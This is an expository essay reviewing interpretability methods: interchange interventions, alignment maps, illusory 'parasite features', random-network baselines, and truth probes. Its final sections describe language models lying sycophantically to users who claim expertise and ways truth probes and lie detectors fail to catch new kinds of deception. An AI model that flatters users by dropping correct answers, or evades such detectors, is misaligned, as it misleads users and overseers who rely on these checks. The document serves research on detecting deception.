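The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find it from a limited number of pairs, and a map that fits those pairs might fail on others. The map in the proof is in effect a table, so learning some entries need not help with the rest. Sutter and colleagues describe this map as an extreme form of overfitting. More interchange interventions in the test would not exclude such a map in theory, since it already handles all of them, but they could make it much harder to learn.

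### Comparing pairs with a trained and a random network

Sutter and colleagues tested trainable maps on the task of comparing pairs, with each object now a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons until it was right more than 99% of the time, and searched it for three algorithms. The first computes both B₁ and B₂. The second computes only B₁ and handles the other pair in its final step. The third, called "identity of first argument", stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end. Each search used 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 for testing. There are only two possible answers, so an IIA of about 50% is no better than guessing.

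With orthogonal maps, the IIA for the first two algorithms was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An observer might conclude that the network compares each pair early on and no longer keeps the results separate by the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the IIA no longer supported this conclusion.

For the algorithm that computes both B₁ and B₂, the most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which has not learned to compare anything. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

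The third algorithm stayed near 50% with all three families, which seems to conflict with the theorem. A follow-up experiment suggests that the reversible network was not powerful enough. Even on the swaps used to train it, the IIA was no higher than 55%. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training swaps, the IIA on those swaps rose above 99%, so the network could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

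The hidden states did contain the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same state. But the trained network had compressed the differences it did not use. The smallest distance was about 0.085 between inputs with the same values of B₁ and B₂, and 0.16 between inputs with different values. In the third layer, the corresponding distances were about 0.0003 and 0.015. To give the first object its own coordinate, a map would have to magnify tiny differences between hidden states.

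I would not read the third algorithm's failure as proof that the network discards the first object.

Maps of limited power can fail, and their success depends on what remains easy to separate in the network. A high IIA with such a map is therefore still some evidence about the network, though weaker than it looks.

### Names in sentences

Language models gave a more extreme result. The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other person. If the observer replaces the variable's value with its value from a sentence where the first person named is the giver, the algorithm answers "Kristi".

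Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. When the researchers used reversible networks as maps, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These maps could also align the algorithm with the two trained models that fail at the task, although IIA was somewhat lower.

The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes a network that solves the task. If a model fails the task, the algorithm is by definition not a causal abstraction of it, since the two disagree even without interventions. But IIA measures only how often they agree after a swap. The map then determines which state the later layers receive, so it can correct the model's mistakes. An observer can guard against this by reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA. If the IIA is higher,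 the map is probably doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that this sometimes happens even with orthogonal maps.

The perfect scores also depended on the names. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they shared none, even complex maps failed on the random 410M model. On the trained model, the reversible network still reached 100%, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. A random model preserves enough information about its input for a map to learn how to handle particular names. The trained model seems to have something more general, which a map can use for names that weren't in its training set. This is the best evidence in the study that the trained model itself represents the variable, and it comes from changing the test sentences while keeping the powerful map.

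A low IIA can also be misleading. For the random 31M model, the loss hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the map's training and then dropped suddenly, so an observer who stopped before the drop would have reported a failure. In a check on five other training runs of the 410M model, one model learned the task, but no search found a good map for it. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the search well enough.

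### Why simpler maps come to suffice

The 410M model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every snapshot, including the first, so it could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

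One possible reason is that training makes a variable have a similar effect on the hidden state in every context, which is what a linear swap needs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how this develops for two concepts, such as shape and colour. They compared the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 if they are parallel. For a simple linear network, they derived its value at the end of training:

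α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets the network learns to produce. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, α is about 0.67. If the targets treat shape and colour independently, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, even if the two interact strongly in the inputs.

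Yang and colleagues did not test alignment maps. The trend towards simpler codes is also not universal. In a deep image network, α rose and then fell during training, levelling off well below 1. Sutter and colleagues saw something similar in a third task, where the IIA for one algorithm with simple maps rose in the last two layers and then fell, while the IIA with reversible networks stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may first have used a simple code and then replaced it with a non-linear one.

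### Limits on the map

An observer who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but one who allows any map can find whatever variable they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Othello-GPT shows that a non-linear map can be acceptable. A disc's colour is s × m, where s encodes whether the disc belongs to the player to move and m encodes which player that is. No linear map of s and m has this product as a coordinate, but φ(s, m) = (s × m, m) does, and it is its own inverse. An observer could write φ down without seeing any hidden states. A good rule would allow this map and exclude a table with 65 million entries, but it is hard to say where to draw the line between them.

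An observer could report the IIA for a range of maps, from the identity to large reversible networks, instead of setting a limit. For the 410M model, this would show the change over training that is not visible with the eight-layer map. It would not settle how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, a question researchers working on probes never agreed on.

The complexity of an alignment map is also hard to measure. In the experiments with pairs, the IIA rose with the width of the reversible network and with the number of coordinates it could swap, so counting layers is not enough. Linear maps can have many parameters too. For an orthogonal map, only the k-dimensional subspace it selects matters, and specifying that subspace within d dimensions takes k(d − k) parameters. Swapping half of a 16-dimensional state takes 64 parameters, while swapping half of the 410M model's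 1,024-dimensional hidden state, as Sutter and colleagues did, takes 262,144.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing every result with results from random networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons.

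For neural networks, the paper recommends running the whole analysis again on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If r of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a powerful map reached an IIA of 100% on the trained network and on all 20 random ones, p would be 1, and the perfect score would be no evidence that training had produced the variable.

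The paper applies this test to probes. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The comparison measures what training has added, so BERT may still contain information about sentiment. Even a random network carries information about the words, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about sentiment.

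The observer therefore also chooses what counts as a random network. In a test of whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places, the baseline kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the vectors passed through the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers. If the baseline had also randomised the word vectors, the comparison would have attributed information already in the trained vectors to the last layers.

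*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that researchers usually report IIA without a measure of uncertainty. With 10,000 test swaps and an IIA of 80%, the standard error from the choice of swaps is only 0.4 percentage points. The search for the map is probably a larger source of error, so repeating the search from different starting points would be more useful than adding test swaps.

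Random baselines take little compute compared with training a model, and they would have shown that the perfect scores on indirect object identification were misleading. But beating these baselines shows only that the trained network differs from a random one, not that it uses the proposed algorithm rather than another.

The third task from Sutter and colleagues tests this. P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs matches. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and checks whether either is true. The other computes Q and "P or R" and checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second. During training, they performed swaps on chosen neurons and rewarded the answers that the intended algorithm predicted.

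With identity and orthogonal maps, the right algorithm had almost 100% IIA in the layer where it was built in. The wrong one reached about 75% in the first group of networks and 65% in the second. With reversible networks as maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both groups. Random networks often scored above 80% with these maps, so a trained network might well beat the random baseline for both algorithms, including the one it was not trained to use.

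This comparison is a good reason to use simple maps by default and to always test a rival algorithm with the same family of maps. It is weaker support for the linear representation hypothesis, because training had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a simple map was bound to find them. If a network had learned a non-linear code by itself, the same comparison might have favoured the wrong algorithm or neither.

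Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation becomes trivial if the translation is wholly unconstrained, much as philosophers have long argued about mappings from physical systems to computations. They look to generalisation and prediction to solve this problem, and the experiment with new names supports them, since it separated the trained model from the random one without restricting the map. Requiring the map to be linear is not enough on its own. Sutter and colleagues later found in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can reach a high IIA by connecting two directions that the model itself does not connect.

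## Interventions that succeed by routes the model does not use

A two-dimensional example shows how an intervention can give the predicted answer without changing the variable in question. Suppose part of a hidden state has a gender coordinate and a number coordinate, with "the woman" at (1, 0) and "the man" at (−1, 0). Later layers make the next verb plural when the number coordinate is above 0.5 and do not use the gender coordinate for this, so both phrases get a singular verb.

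An observer now tests the absurd hypothesis that the model gives women plural verbs and men singular ones. The observer's alignment map is a 45-degree rotation, so one of the new coordinates runs along v = (1/√2, 1/√2). Copying this coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives

(−1, 0) + [v·(1, 0) − v·(−1, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The number coordinate is now 1 and the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model does not connect gender with number. The observer's edit connected them by writing part of a measured difference in gender into the number coordinate. If the observer had copied both coordinates, the state would have been (1, 0) and the verb would have stayed singular.

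### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS, which trains the alignment map on final answers alone, can find directions like this in real models. The paper's construction adds two directions. The first is disconnected, meaning that activations on the two prompts differ along it but it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but activations on the two prompts have the same value along it. Patching along the sum uses the difference along the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

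"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives a small example, a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Here h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the sum of the h₁ and h₂ directions gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though h₃, the only unit that normally passes the input on, still holds 1.

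Makelov and colleagues studied a real case, indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where the model has to answer with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. It computes 3,072 activations, which a matrix then reduces to 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes to the activations have no effect on anything later.

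Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the name's position, once in the block's activations and once in the hidden state after layer 8. They measured how much a patch reduced the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. At 0% the patch changes nothing, and above 100% the model on average scores the wrong name higher, as intended.

| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Hidden state after layer 8 |
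|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the hidden state is invisible to all later layers, so for the right-hand column they removed the part that the three most important later heads cannot read.)

In the hidden state, the direction keeps its effect in every version of the test. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on a component that cannot itself affect the model's output, and patching the whole block's activations slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so that direction did not come from training. They obtained similar results for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch could change the model's answer for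 the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

They admit that the block might instead contain two real signals about the name's position that normally cancel out, and that the patch might separate them. They consider this unlikely because the same construction should work in almost any feed-forward block between two parts of a network that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of these blocks contained such pairs. They recommend searching in the hidden state, which all information at that position must pass through, and checking more than the final answer.

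### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that overlap with a null space is ordinary, because a network's activations can naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers.

To show this, they apply the null-space test to h₃ in the small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject the one direction that both sides consider faithful.

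This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The effect shrinks because the remainder has a length of only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through the remainder, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1 and restores the output to 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this example it removes the drop. The illusory direction also passes the test after rescaling, because its remainder lies on the same line, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are still right that overlap with the null space is not suspicious in itself.

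Their other objections are about the experiments. The patch in the feed-forward block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer their softer measure because several parts of a network can contribute to the same task. GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and the patch lowers that ratio to about 6, a reduction of 46.7% on a logarithmic scale. This is a real effect, but an observer who relied on IIA would not have reported a variable there. For the facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact.

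The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the hidden state and 4% in the feed-forward block, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. The groups disagree mainly about what a successful patch is evidence for. It does show that an observer can influence the answer from inside the block, but the −8% from replacing the whole block is good evidence that the block doesn't supply the name's position when GPT-2 reads an ordinary sentence.

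### States that the model does not normally produce

A patch can also create a hidden state that no prompt would produce. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, with enough patches, the same thing happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce states that diverge from the natural ones in practice.

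Some departures from the model's usual activations are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 5 with a 3 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being tested. It might not affect a claim about what a series of layers computes together, but still mislead an observer about one of those layers.

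For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a circuit that reads four numbers and computes

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The circuit answers A if any of the three is positive, and B otherwise. The natural A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate nothing.

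A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the answer for both B states, but by a hidden route for one and an ordinary route for the other. The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives A only through u₃, a unit that no natural state activates. The other B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which gives A through u₁, a unit that natural A states use.

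Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. It does not survive in this circuit, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the patch that worked through u₁ would also fail this check, because both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and the circuit answers B there.

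Damage may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended circuit with a third answer, C, and a context value, the patch through u₃ gives A when the context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives C, which no natural state does in that range. An observer who tested only values below 0.75 would not notice the damage.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the distance between the distributions of patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps worked better on classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural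 states make hidden routes less likely but do not rule them out.

In the verb example, a sentence about "the keys" has a plural subject and no gender, so its natural state might be (0, 1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" would then produce a state that is normal for the sentence about "the keys" but not for the one being patched.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues study such cases in *Parasite Features*. A discriminative direction separates prompts into two groups, such as those with masculine and feminine subjects. A steering direction changes the output predictably when an observer pushes the hidden state along it. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that results when an alignment map links a discriminative direction to a steering direction, although the model itself does not link the two.

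The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case. In general, the model may use the discriminative direction for another purpose, so that direction need not lie in a null space. The steering direction need not be dormant either. In the example, the model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the number coordinate whenever the subject is plural.

For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

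h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. The only constraint is that r·w = 1. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general linear map can read gender and write mostly number. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, k), patching "the woman" into "the man" gives (−1, 0) + 2(1, k) = (1, 2k), so the verb becomes plural if k is above 0.25. The gender coordinate even ends up with its correct value for a woman.

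Theorem 1 of *Parasite Features* gives general conditions under which a suitable k exists, where k is the distance that the edit moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference it reads. Its main condition amounts to

(m + s) / 2d < g / e

and any k between the two sides will do. Here

- d is how far each group lies from the midpoint along the discriminative direction;
- e is the largest difference within a group along that direction;
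- s is the threshold on the steering direction beyond which the output is fixed;
- m is the furthest any natural state lies along the steering direction;
- g is the smallest distance from a natural state to the threshold.

A swap between groups always pushes the state past the threshold if k exceeds the left side, and a swap within a group never does if k is below the right side. The two directions can be orthogonal and concern unrelated things.

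The proof also needs a condition missing from the theorem, which is that the network gives the algorithm's answer when there is no intervention. This is needed because the proof shows only that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged. A model that adds correctly meets the condition, but the model in the verb example does not. Patching one woman into another leaves a singular verb, although the hypothesis predicts a plural. The gender algorithm is therefore not an exact abstraction of the model under any map, even if it passes every test with subjects of different genders.

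A second theorem, for rotations, needs stricter conditions because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups. The groups must be far apart compared with the steering threshold (d > m + s), and the states within each group must vary little along both directions. The example meets these conditions, since d is 1 and m + s is 0.5. If the gender coordinates were only 0.2 and −0.2, the best rotation would raise the number coordinate to 0.2, which is not enough, whereas a linear map with k = 2 would raise it to 0.8.

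### The carry in Llama 3.1

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a slightly more flexible family of maps, which also apply an invertible linear transformation to only two of the rotated coordinates. The observer then swaps one of those two. This gives the observer just enough freedom to read along one direction and write along another in the same plane.

In the first experiment, Pythia-1B's task was to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations had some effect, but the maps with the linear step had a stronger and more consistent effect. Finding this variable does no harm by itself, because no researcher would seriously propose it.

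The carried 1 is more worrying, because *MIB* had proposed it as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but rotations could not align the carried 1 with the model's hidden states. With the linear step, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested them on 1,000 other pairs. At layer 20, at least 96.6% of the interventions gave the predicted answer. An observer who saw only this result would probably conclude that Llama carries the 1 and stores it in a slightly complicated way.

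But Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every one of these maps also succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Llama is unlikely to add 3 when the ones digits sum to ten or more, so success with 10 is weak evidence that it carries.

### Mapping the plane

Sutter and colleagues also examined the plane on which the linear step acts. For each point in a grid, they picked a random test prompt, set the prompt's two coordinates to that point, let the model finish and recorded how the output changed. They call the resulting map of the plane an intervention landscape.

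Sums with and without a carry form two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer does not change. The regions that add or subtract 10 lie along the other diagonal. Suppose, for illustration, that sums with a carry are at (1, −1) and sums without one are at (−1, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from a sum with a carry into one without gives (1, 1), which adds 10. Copying it the other way gives (−1, −1), which subtracts 10. Both answers agree with the school method.

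If the observer copies both coordinates instead, the state moves to (1, −1), where sums with a carry naturally lie, and the answer stays the same. The unchanged answer would be very surprising if the plane held a carry that the model used. A similar result occurred in GPT-2, where patching one direction in the feed-forward block had an effect but patching the whole block did not.

The landscape also suggests that the steering direction adds 10 to the answer rather than setting a carry. The regions for adding and subtracting 10 are clean even though the researchers chose the sums at random, so the direction seems to have this effect whether or not a sum already has a carry. Setting the carry to 1 in 27 + 64 would leave the answer at 91, because that sum already has a carry.

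As a control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same family of maps on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, where singular subjects take singular verbs. Prompts lie in the region of the mapped space that produces verbs matching their subjects in number, so one direction can both separate singular from plural prompts and steer the output.

Sutter and colleagues also treat a right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite feature. I would put more weight on where the prompts lie, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions but cannot move a prompt out of the region that produces that prompt's output.

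### Other tasks and models

In another test, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment, which should depend on the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the answer depend on the noun instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The parasite feature generalised to nouns and adjectives that the map had not seen in training. On these, swaps between the two kinds of noun made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one.

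Rotations are not always safe either. On the task with gender and verbs, the linear step had a stronger effect than rotations in Qwen2-1.5B, with best scores of 2.83 and 2.03 on a logarithmic scale. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 with the step and 2.53 without it. Sutter and colleagues leave the cause open, but rotations may have already found a parasite feature in GPT-2 Medium.

### Removing the plane

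Erasing a variable that the model depends on should damage its performance. Sutter and colleagues tested this by erasing the plane they had found for the carry and letting Llama finish each sum. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of ±0.13.

The plane may matter a little, since 98.8% is below the average for random planes by about two and a half times that spread. But the loss is about three sums in a thousand. Nearly half of all sums need a carry, so a model that relied on this plane alone for the carry should have made far more errors.

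Removal is a better test of necessity than patching, but it can miss parts that a model uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models on ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy. Llama might also keep a second copy of the carry outside the plane. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the small loss strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use the plane.

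### What might still represent the carry

Parasite features also lack a precise definition. The two directions have to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They suggest that two directions are usually independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the output that the steering direction controls. Gender and verb number are unrelated, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are closely related, so the conclusion about Llama has to be based on the experiments with the plane.

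Those experiments are evidence against one proposed location and encoding of the carry, but Llama could still represent it non-linearly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes hidden states that cluster by the digit the model is about to write, with each cluster divided by the incoming carry. Hidden states arranged this way contain information about the carry, but moving them along a single direction might not change it in every cluster.

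Models can learn to represent a carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, encodes the incoming carry at those spaces. The hidden states at the spaces lie along a ring, and sums with more distinct carry values cover more of it. The paper suggests that large pretrained models may differ because their training data never required systematic carrying. If Llama adds by combining helices, it may not need a carry.

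More flexible maps are a natural next step, but their scores will be hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on the part of *MIB* about locating causal variables. We would expect this if models encode some variables non-linearly, but also if the extra flexibility makes parasite features easier to build. For the carry, a researcher could help separate these explanations by training the same kind of map to change the answer by 3 instead of 10. If that works equally well, the success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds.

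## Whether a mapping keeps working in new contexts

A map that passes every check on sums in one wording may still fail on prompts of another kind, and a stable attribution has to hold there too. Suppose a probe reads the carry almost perfectly from prompts like "The sum of 27 and 64 is" but fails on prompts like "27+64=". There are at least three possible reasons:

1. The model doesn't use a carry for the second kind of prompt. For example, it might have memorised many sums in that format.
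2. The model uses a carry for both kinds but encodes it differently, perhaps along another direction.
3. The probe never read the carry. It read something that went along with the carry in its training prompts, such as the tens digit of the answer.

Further tests can help distinguish these reasons. If a new probe trained on the second kind of prompt also fails, the hidden states probably don't contain the carry in a form such probes can read, which fits the first reason. If the new probe succeeds, the observer can intervene along its direction to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To check for a correlate, the observer can keep the original wording and vary the tens digits. These tests are harder to design for the truth of a sentence, because many properties correlate with truth.

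### Truth and the word "not"

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly. But *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that probes for truth could fail when statements were simply negated. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b's hidden states for short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a subject left out of the training. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would have done better, since about half of the negated statements were true. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data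 raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

Scores below 50% suggest that the probes read a correlate. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product ny then indicates whether the statement would be true without the "not". Suppose the hidden state is

h = (ay, bny)

with a and b positive, and a probe weights each coordinate by its size. Its score is

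a(ay) + b(bny) = (a² + b²n)y

This is (a² + b²)y on affirmative statements, which always has the right sign, and (a² − b²)y on negated ones, which always has the wrong sign if b is larger than a. The first coordinate of the hidden state contains the truth for both kinds of statement, but the affirmative training data gives no reason to choose that coordinate over the other.

*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 reply, explained the failures similarly, using a two-dimensional truth subspace. Its classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. So the failure under negation came from the probes and their training data, and is poor evidence that models don't represent truth.

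Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe p on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". More tests of logical consistency would have ruled out this solution, but others would remain. For example, a probe could track what some well-informed person believes, which could be just as consistent as the truth.

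### One truth direction or several

A probe that works on negated statements may still fail on a new subject or task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. They used seven datasets, including trivia, biology questions and arithmetic, and report their main results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets, but transferred poorly between most other pairs. Training a probe on six datasets did not make it transfer well to the seventh.

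Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. They also found that adding up the separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. They take this as a sign that the directions don't overlap, because overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions that agreed would reinforce each other, so the result is weak evidence by itself that the directions don't overlap.

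In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because training on one domain may not find it. They propose that models contain truth directions of varying generality. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

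One kind was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a case as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. For the other kind, they used a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements after this prompt as lies, because the user expected false ones.

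The second test depends heavily on that choice of labels. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly detected whether the model followed its instructions would have an AUROC of 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes did neither. In the other direction, a probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

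A probe trained on all of the domains together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist. In one sense they do, but a direction can work everywhere without there being one variable behind it. Suppose that in domain d the hidden state is h = y u_d, and that the directions u₁, …, u_D for the different domains are orthogonal and have length 1. A probe trained on a single domain is then useless on the others. But the sum w = u₁ + … + u_D gives

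w·h = y

in every domain, because all the other terms vanish. This would also explain why Azizian and colleagues could add up their probes with so little loss. The good transfer among the five ordinary types is better evidence of something shared, since each of those probes saw only one type.

The difference matters most for new kinds of lies. The sum would fail in a domain that nobody included, because it has no term for that domain. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training lie detectors on data that are as varied as possible, and warn that new types of deception may still go undetected.

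Interventions also raise doubts about the general direction. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along various truth directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test may have put the general direction at a disadvantage because it also had to fit sycophancy. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

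Whether two truth directions count as similar depends on the measure. The ordinary cosine between probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer. Ying and colleagues did much better, at 98%, with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose the states have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate, 0.01 along the second, and no covariance between them. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The weighted cosine is 0.83, because the probes disagree only along a coordinate that hardly varies.

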